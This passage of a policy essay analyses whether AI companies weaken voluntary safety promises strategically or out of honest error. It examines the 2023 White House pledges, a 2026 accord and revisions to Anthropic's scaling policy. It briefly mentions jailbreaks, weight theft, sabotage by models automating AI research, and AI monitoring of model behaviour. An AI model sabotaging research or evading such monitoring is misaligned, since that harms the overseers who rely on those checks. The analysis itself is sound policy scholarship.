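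When a company changes a promise, the timing is more useful for ruling out underbidding than for proving it. A company that plans to drop a promise has good reason to keep it until it becomes a burden, because the company benefits from it in the meantime. If the company loosens the promise years before any model comes near the threshold, underbidding is a poor explanation. But a change the week before a launch fits an honest underestimate almost as well as it fits underbidding, since that is when a company finds out that its filters don't work.

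The result also depends on which version of a promise an investigator starts from. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish road and rail projects through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average as projects moved from early to late planning, but by only 7% between the final go-ahead and completion. Someone who started at the go-ahead would miss most of the increase, even though projects were already hard to cancel by then. Similarly, an investigator should compare an AI company's current policy with the version people relied on, which may be several revisions old.

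Most companies that weaken a safety promise will already have benefited from it, because the good publicity comes when they announce the promise and the burden of keeping it comes later. Asking whether a company benefited before weakening its promise therefore helps mainly when the answer is no, since a company that corrects its promise before anyone has acted on it gains little from having made it.

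The best test of efficient adaptation is whether the company replaced the protection it dropped with another, but the published wording can mislead outsiders about which protections are in place. A commitment that disappears from a framework may survive elsewhere, so Zhu checked companion documents before treating one as removed. Stelling and colleagues add that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public policy, or do the reverse. Outsiders who find no substitute in the text have reason to ask for one, but they can't conclude that the company has none.

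### Why one-sided changes don't prove intent

If companies were making honest mistakes, one might expect some promises to turn out too strict and others too lenient, so revisions would go in both directions. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made this argument about budgets. He wrote that honest errors should produce "a less biased distribution of errors in forecasts around zero", and he attributed the persistent cost overruns largely to deliberate misrepresentation.

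Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that honest forecasts can produce one-sided errors if the forecasts affect which projects go ahead. Suppose nine AI companies are considering a safeguard that would cost each of them 50. Three estimate the cost at 30, three at 50 and three at 70, so the estimates are right on average. Each company will promise the safeguard only if it expects to pay less than 40. Only the three that estimated 30 make the promise, and all three find that the safeguard costs 20 more than they expected. If they then loosen their promises, every revision goes in the same direction, although nobody lied.

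To estimate the size of this effect, Eliasson and Fosgerau ran simulations based on 461 proposed Swedish transport projects. They treated the official figures as the true costs and benefits, added random errors to create forecasts, and picked the 100 projects that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation (their typical size) of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average. When it was 50%, they cost about 30% more. Average overruns in a survey of 21 empirical studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of a realistic size.

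If a government reacts to overruns by approving only projects with even more favorable forecasts, it makes the problem worse, because it picks more of the overly optimistic ones. A public that rewards only the most ambitious safety promises may do the same.

Eliasson and Fosgerau wrote that they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception by project promoters.

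Published revisions to AI promises would lean towards weakening for another reason, even if safeguards turned out cheaper than expected as often as they turned out more expensive. If a safeguard is cheaper than expected, the company can keep its promise, or do more than it promised, without changing the text. If it is more expensive, the company has a reason to publish a revision. This is one reason for caution about Zhu's finding that three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

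The same problem affects evidence that links aggressive bids to later renegotiation. *Aggressive bidding and the renegotiation of concession contracts* (2023) found that, among 113 Peruvian concessions, a 1% increase in how aggressively a firm bid was associated with a 2.4–3% increase in the probability of renegotiation. The paper presents this as confirmation that firms bid aggressively in order to renegotiate. But firms that honestly underestimated their costs would also have bid aggressively and needed to renegotiate later.

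An industry-wide trend towards weaker promises is poor evidence about any particular company, because a minority of companies could account for most of it. In Eliasson's Swedish data on project costs, a minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the growth, while the most common change was around zero.

### What outsiders can't separate

Strategic underbidding and honest underestimation are the hardest to tell apart. In both cases, the company may collect the benefits, find the promise too expensive and loosen it just before it binds, without putting anything equally protective in its place. The main difference is what the company expected when it made the promise, and the public record seldom shows that.

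Courts face the same difficulty in fraud cases. In a ruling published by New York Courts, the judge agreed with a defendant that his co-defendant's broken promises alone were not enough to infer that he intended fraud. A plaintiff who alleges an insincere promise has to provide facts about what the defendant intended when making it.

Ayres and Klass offer a partial way around this. People care about a promiser's intentions mainly because they want to know how likely the promise is to be kept, so a court could look at that likelihood instead. Suppose Northlake had promised filters that were 99% effective within six months, but had assigned two engineers and never managed more than 80% in earlier tests. An investigator could conclude that Northlake would probably break the promise, without knowing what anyone there privately thought.

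That still wouldn't show whether Northlake lied or just didn't check. Ayres and Klass point out that people can misstate their own intentions without knowing it, and they propose a separate, lesser liability for careless promisers. Many AI promises could fall into this category, because a company may sincerely want to keep a promise but never work out what that would require.

Underbidding is also hard to distinguish from mere talk, because the company didn't intend to do what it said in either case. Internal records could show whether the promise ever delayed a launch, changed a budget or led to an extra test. If it did, the promise was more than talk, even if the company planned to renegotiate it later.

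When a company blames competition for revising a safety promise, outsiders can often confirm that a rival released a similar model with weaker safeguards, but they can't easily tell whether that release caused the revision or provided an excuse for it. If the rival later adopts equal safeguards and the company still doesn't restore its promise, competition was probably not the whole reason.

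## The pledges made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made pledges to the White House. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government, so they can be treated as a first round of bids. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

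The companies made eight promises. For product safety, they would have staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and would share information about risks with each other and with governments. For security, they would protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. To earn public trust, they would help people recognise AI-made sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI to tackle problems such as climate change and cancer.

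The three-page text gives no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough. Under the seventh promise, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company could do that by giving its safety staff a veto over launches, or perhaps just by adding two people to the team.

The July text covered only models ahead of the industry frontier. For the September signatories, the White House changed this to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Without the change, a company well behind the leaders would have promised very little.

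### What the companies got in return

The Biden administration did not offer to hold off regulating. In its announcement it promised to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe", and in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the order made companies tell the government how their models had done in safety tests, and relied largely on voluntary promises. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes the order as applying mainly to government bodies, not private companies.

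If the companies hoped their pledges would prevent binding rules, that hope failed about three months later, when Biden signed an order that included some. The pledges may still have made the order milder, but there is no way to know what he would have signed without them.

The government dropped its side first, when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The companies' promises remained in place, but the White House had never set up any way to monitor them.

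### How the companies scored

No official body monitors compliance, so the best evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They used the wording of the pledges to split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items. The promise on model weights became three items: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

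Two of the researchers separately scored all sixteen companies on every item, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the pledges caused much of the disagreement.

The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had had the least time to comply. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%.

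The researchers suspect that the July companies' business practices matched the pledges better. Six of the seven July companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, is not a member and scored 37%, closer to the September group. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's score supports the researchers' suspicion, and what a company builds probably matters more here than when it signed.

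Scores varied even more between items than between companies:

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses of the model | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for all the dangers listed in the pledge | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
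| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Some of the high scores are generous. All sixteen companies got credit for the forum item by belonging to the same government-run consortium. The promise to help people recognise AI-made sound and images has the highest average of the eight, at 92%, but half the companies had nothing to label because they made no models that produce sound or images. Leaving that promise out lowers the overall average from 53% to about 47%.

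The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft led with two items out of three. The study gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because five companies with at most two items each could have met no more than 10 of the 48 items, or 21%.

Every company published what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but few showed that they had paid for protections customers never see. They may have skimped on those protections, like the water company that skimps on pipes the town can't inspect, but the study's method would produce much the same pattern if the hidden work were excellent. If Northlake vetted its staff and kept its weights in a guarded building but told nobody, it would score zero. Describing security in detail can also help thieves, and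 only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A low score therefore means only that a company hasn't shown it kept a promise.

The method can also make a company look better than it should, because the researchers credited any constructive step, even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

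In a 2024 article for MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä reached similar results by a different method, asking the original seven companies what they had done. Six replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* summarises their answers as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-made content, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

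Neither piece of work shows how much the pledges changed what companies did. A company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 gets the same point as one that started because it had promised to. The researchers suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did for each promise, partly so that outsiders can tell these cases apart.

### Was 2023 a lowball bid?

Three of the six tests for a lowball promise (timing, direction and substitution) compare the promise with a later revision. The only known revision of the 2023 text, the September change of scope, made it stricter, and nobody has had to ask for easier terms.

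The pledges gave companies two ways out from the start. The July scope clause left each company to judge whether its new model was ahead of the industry, and another clause ended the promises once regulation covered the same issues. The second depends on a public event, but whether that event has happened is open to argument now that California regulates some of the same practices and Congress doesn't.

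The companies also got good publicity on the day of the announcement, as they would have with nearly any pledge, honest or not.

The public record shows little about what executives expected in July 2023. They presumably expected to continue their existing practices, which already covered much of the list of commitments. The pledge to secure model weights is the most likely to have been a real underbid, because good security is expensive and outsiders can't see whether it exists. Testing this would require the companies' security plans and budgets from mid-2023. If a company promised to protect its weights while planning to spend nothing on doing so, the promise would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

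The available evidence suggests that the 2023 pledges were a mix of easy promises that companies kept and vague ones that hardly constrained them. Strategic underbidding explains little of this, because a company can meet a vague pledge with little effort and never need to renegotiate it.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceX. Four of the six companies had also been among the seven that made pledges in July 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which were also among those seven, did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others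 agreed to it.

In public procurement the buyer normally writes the specification, but one of the bidders, Zuckerberg, drafted the 2026 accord, according to Semafor and Politico reporting summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. He discussed it with Huang and sent round a draft, and two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text. In 2023 the government had consulted the companies on its own draft.

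The 2026 pledge is one page long. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Rugaber and colleagues, each company promises "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' findings. The pledge adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

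This time the companies had much of their reward before they signed. Earlier the same day, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A company doesn't need to bid high for what the government has already promised, which may help to explain why the accord commits the companies to so little.

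The public and Congress were also an audience for the accord. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". A worried voter or member of Congress might take that as a reason to wait before demanding a law. Amodei and Zuckerberg were more modest, and both called the accord "a start".

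### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists them from the White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
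| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission can act on broken public promises, so its chairman, who helped agree the dates, has some power to enforce them. But a case would be hard to build, because the commission would have to show that a company had misled consumers by, for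 instance, hiring its auditor in February.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 pledges about who should check a company's work and by when, and less specific about the work:

| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the draft | The Biden administration, consulting the companies | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials |
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 6 |
| Length | Three pages | One page |
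| Main subject | What to test, protect and publish | Who checks the company's controls |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Check on compliance | None | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty | None | None |

The 2023 text named biological weapons, hacking and other dangers that companies should test for. Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standards, and its auditor assesses the resulting controls. An auditor can confirm that Northlake follows its standards even if those standards are poor. The audit findings go to a committee of the company's board, so they may not reach the employees, customers and legislators who rely on the promise.

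Still, the dates are an improvement. By New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The 2023 pledges could not be checked so simply. Neither can the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026 and which sets no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

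### What would count as renegotiating the accord

The companies have arguably renegotiated the accord once already. They signed it without dates in September and accepted dates in December, which made the terms stricter. A company planning to back out of its promises would have had reason to resist them, although dates without penalties are easy to accept.

A later deadline would be the clearest example of renegotiation in the other direction. If Northlake had signed and then announced in January that its minimum standards would be ready in June, it would have changed the terms, whether or not the task force agreed. Its consent would make the change more orderly, but would not help an employee who had taken a job at Northlake because of the original promise.

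Some disappointing outcomes would not count as renegotiation. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting by 31 January, so a company that tries and misses the date has still kept its pledge. The auditors have no deadline, so a slow audit would not change the terms. If Congress turned the four layers into law, the companies would be following a path that the accord itself suggests.

The auditor is a harder case because the word "independent" leaves a lot unspecified. Northlake might hire a consultancy that reads its policies but has no access to its models. If Northlake does this from the start, it has filled a gap in the accord with an undemanding option, and relying parties can object before they depend on the audit. If it first gives the auditor access to its models and later withdraws that access, it has weakened the promise without changing its wording.

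The roadmaps due on 31 December may matter more than the accord. None of the accord's four layers is a pause commitment, and hiring an auditor costs a large AI company very little, so the signatories have little reason to back out of what they have promised so far. A roadmap could contain a more expensive commitment. Suppose Northlake's says that by June 2027 it will monitor everyone who can reach its model weights, and in May it replaces "everyone" with "senior staff". The accord's text would stay the same, but Northlake would have materially changed a promise it had published under the accord. An outsider would need a copy of the December version to notice.

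An early request for easier terms would be the most suspicious. Latin American operators raised doubts about their bids by reopening contracts about a year after signing. An AI company that asked to relax its January deadline would be asking within two months of agreeing to it. Conditions in AI can change a good deal in two months, so the company might have a real excuse, but it would have to name something it could not have foreseen on 3 December.

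## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2025

The early promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were unusually specific. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare its promises from September 2023 with those from May 2025, when it first released a model under the policy's stronger safeguards.

### Version 1.0

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The levels concerned only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

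| Level | Which models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Models that make catastrophic misuse much more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or that can act on their own to a limited degree | Security that should stop criminals and terrorists, and no release until expert attackers fail to get dangerous help from the model |
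| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It would stop training if its security was inadequate. If only its protections against misuse were inadequate, it could keep training the model but not release it.

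Anthropic had to notice danger early enough to stop in time. It promised to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It also aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units, just below the warning level, would be tested again at 396, still well below 600.

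If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could resume after writing a new one and updating the policy. Otherwise it had to finish the safeguards before resuming. Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", and it expected the third-level requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

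Anthropic allowed one exception, for "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. If AI would help in the defence, Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

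An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. In a footnote meant to prevent a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that it could not excuse a catastrophic risk from its own models by pointing to similar risks from other companies' models.

The narrow exception mattered less than it seemed, because Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy. The company had to publish a change before acting on it, and it expected most changes to be incremental.

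### The competitor clause

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the emergency exception with a competitor clause. If another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk.

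| | Exception in version 1.0 | Clause in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct could trigger it | "A clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other developer of frontier AI |
| How serious the danger had to be | Imminent global catastrophe | "A serious risk for the world" |
| Why loosening would be justified | AI would help in the defence | Anthropic would add only a little risk |
| What Anthropic would do in return | Consult governments and explain itself publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

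Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. The clause also reversed the reasoning of the 2023 footnote, under which other companies' dangerous models were not an excuse. If Northlake and Southmere both adopted such a clause and neared the threshold without safeguards, each could cite the other as its reason for going ahead.

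Anthropic described the most notable changes in a changelog at the end of version 2.0, but left this one out. That makes it a silent revision, meaning a material change that the company's own account of its changes omits. The term implies nothing about motive, and Anthropic included the clause in the published policy. But an employee who read only the changelog would have learned that Anthropic was maintaining its commitment to adequate safeguards, but not about the new exit clause.

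Version 2.0 also made a pause less likely. If the third-level safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It still promised not to train an equally capable or stronger model without third-level security. Anthropic dropped the promise to plan its finances for a pause, and now promised to prepare procedures for pausing and to warn "internal stakeholders" that a pause was possible.

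Anthropic loosened some terms because of experience. It admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. That is a plausible lesson from a year's practice, though the extension also made it easier for Anthropic to meet a deadline it had just missed.

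### The fourth safety level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each safety level before training models that reached the level below it, so that it would know early what it needed to build. This was valuable because Anthropic guessed that fourth-level security would need new research and "multiple years of advance planning".

Version 2.0 did not include the general rule. Anthropic wrote instead that it was working on the thresholds for fourth-level safeguards and would test against them before releasing any model that needed third-level safeguards.

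Anthropic added two capability thresholds in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. They covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also acknowledges that it had "decided not to maintain" the 2023 promise. Its reason was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so a model might be close to one threshold and far from another.

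In place of the old rule, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it. Anthropic had defined the next dangerous abilities about seven weeks before it released its first model under third-level safeguards, but it had not yet said what fourth-level protection would involve. The new rule allowed it to wait until a model was about to need that protection.

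Anthropic calls version 2.1 a set of "minor updates" on its web page about the policy. The page mentions the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced.

### Which insiders the security had to stop

The third-level security standard is supposed to stop most attackers, including Anthropic's own employees, from stealing a model's weights. In version 2.0, the company excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service.

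On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the threats its standard covers. An insider counts as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover an engineer with gambling debts who can request an hour's access, even if no government is backing them.

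Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced third-level protections for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It was the first model the company released under the standard.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, the biological threat it had in mind required large numbers of people to use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to lead to that. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so they added little risk. Second, Anthropic said the danger from models that automate AI research came mainly from sabotage by the models inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

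The second reason is stronger than the first. A thief who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model that Anthropic couldn't recall, whereas Anthropic can patch a jailbreak. In version 1.0, Anthropic had treated the theft of a third-level model as a significant catastrophic risk. The changelog cites no new test or event that would explain why the company changed its mind in the week before a launch.

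The new wording could still be an honest correction that Anthropic wrote down only when the standard was about to apply. Or Anthropic may have checked its security, found that it couldn't stop these employees and changed the standard to match. Its internal security reviews from that spring would probably show which explanation is right. Anthropic publicly described the change as "a minor revision".

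### "Binds them to a mast"

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people debate AI risk, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them the way Ulysses was bound in the *Odyssey*, when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song however much he wanted to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post thezvi wrote after the 2026 rewrite, collects Habryka's account and several replies from staff.

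The clearest written example comes from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause commitment. He has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. His original words are consistent with that explanation, but a critic worried about whether Anthropic would stop could easily have taken them as reassurance.

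Another employee, Drake Thomas, went further and conceded that much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company later took. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. But he pointed out that no version of the policy had explained what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change.

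Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he had never seen a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, hoping it would push companies to build safeguards and give regulators practices to copy. He wished the original policy had given less of an impression of one-sided commitments. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of those promises.

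Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent. But thezvi notes that Karnofsky didn't work at Anthropic when it made the promises, so his expectations are weak evidence of what the company intended. His account of the general idea behind scaling policies also fits Anthropic's first policy poorly. METR's introduction to such policies, published a week after version 1.0, suggested that companies leave themselves room to continue if less careful rivals rushed ahead. Anthropic's exception was much narrower, so a reader who compared the two would have thought Anthropic was promising more.

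Williams and Freund take a middle position. They think the escape clause always made the pause commitment conditional, but that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and didn't correct it. Their first point describes version 2.0 more accurately than version 1.0, whose escape clause didn't cover ordinary competition.

### The safeguards Anthropic did build

The best evidence that Anthropic's policy was not a lowball bid is that the company built the third-level safeguards. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began putting them in place before any of its models required them. They included filters against misuse and limits on the flow of data out of Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to steal a complete set of model weights.

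This took a lot of work. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected that third-level security would require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related work. The filters needed continuing work from many departments and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. He is defending his own project, but he is also frank about the parts he thinks failed.

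Anthropic could also have easily avoided third-level protection for Opus 4. When it released the model, Anthropic had not determined that the model's abilities required this protection, but it could no longer confidently rule that out, and its policy then required it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and one other officer made that judgement, and they could have declared the model safe enough for the second level. Anthropic did release the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at that level.

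This is hard to reconcile with a plan to promise safeguards and never deliver them. It also rules out the possibility that this part of the policy was only talk. It is weaker evidence about the pause commitment, because a company might willingly pay for filters and still never intend to stop training.

### Six tests

The original exit terms are evidence against underbidding. A company that expected to need a way out would probably have written a looser exception than one for global emergencies. However, Anthropic risked little by offering a strict exception because it could amend the policy, and it widened the exception thirteen months later.

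Evidence of what insiders expected is mixed. According to thezvi, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Thomas recalls thinking for some time that Anthropic was relatively unlikely to pause alone. Thomas also says that by January 2025 many staff could see early discussion of something like the 2026 rewrite. If so, people who joined Anthropic that spring because of the published policy were relying on terms that the company was already reconsidering. This doesn't show that anyone in 2023 planned to loosen the policy.

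Anthropic added the competitor clause seven months before it released Opus 4, too early to be a last-minute escape. It made the insider change eight days before the release, which fits both underbidding and an honest underestimate of how hard the security would be to achieve.

Anthropic had benefited from the policy by then, though a company acting honestly would have benefited as much. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, described the pause commitment as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of Anthropic's policy. Thomas agrees that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

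The revisions loosened some terms and tightened others. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could automate AI research, a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, and protection from retaliation for staff who reported violations. Outside reviews and protected complaints make loosening harder to hide, so a company making a lowball bid would have had little reason to add them.

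The insider change looks worst when judged on substitution, because Anthropic argued that the dropped protection was unnecessary and promised nothing in its place. Its employees may still have faced strict controls. In October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans to end permanent high-level access to model weights and require a colleague's approval for temporary access, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had carried them out.

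Overall, these tests suggest honest underestimation and learning more than a planned underbid, though the insider change is the most doubtful case. They can't show whether Anthropic ever meant to keep the pause commitment. Anthropic had third-level safeguards in place when it released Opus 4, so keeping the commitment had not yet required it to hold back a finished model while its rivals sold theirs.

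## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, and its slowdown in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy as version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. It had previously introduced the policy as "a public commitment" that it would not build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, but the new version contains no such general promise. In November, however, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's behaviour.

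### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 has two lists of safeguards, one that Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its rivals do and one that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic intends to promote the industry list through research, lobbying and its own example, but wrote that it could not commit to following it alone.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
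| If safeguards aren't ready | Hold back training or release, unless a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors are safe |
| Security beyond the third level | Describe it before training or releasing a model that needs it | Recommend it to the industry |
| Thresholds for automating AI research | Two | One, at the higher end |
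| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on models' abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review | A roughly annual check on procedure | The same check, plus a review of some Risk Reports |

Anthropic's strongest security measure is now among its recommendations for the industry rather than its plans for itself. If a model could help a well-funded team of experts make a biological weapon far more destructive than covid-19, Anthropic recommends that its developer reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or alter the weights. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing third-level ones to more kinds of use, and to give governments policy advice.

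Anthropic recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research guard even against their own chief executives. Nine months earlier, it had stopped requiring its own third-level security to protect against employees with access to model weights. Its plan for itself partly closes that gap, because it will keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

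Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can greatly accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their precautions.

Suppose Northlake adopts these terms and builds such a model before its safeguards are ready, while Southmere, a careless competitor, is three months behind. Northlake may continue because it has no secure lead and its competitors aren't all safe. This situation is probably normal in the industry. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November, which says that American frontier companies are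 "rarely more than a few months apart". Under the 2024 competitor clause, a careless rival was grounds for an exception, but under version 3.0 the promise doesn't apply at all if even one careless rival is close behind.

### A single threshold for automated research

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0 keeps only a high threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 average pace, into one.

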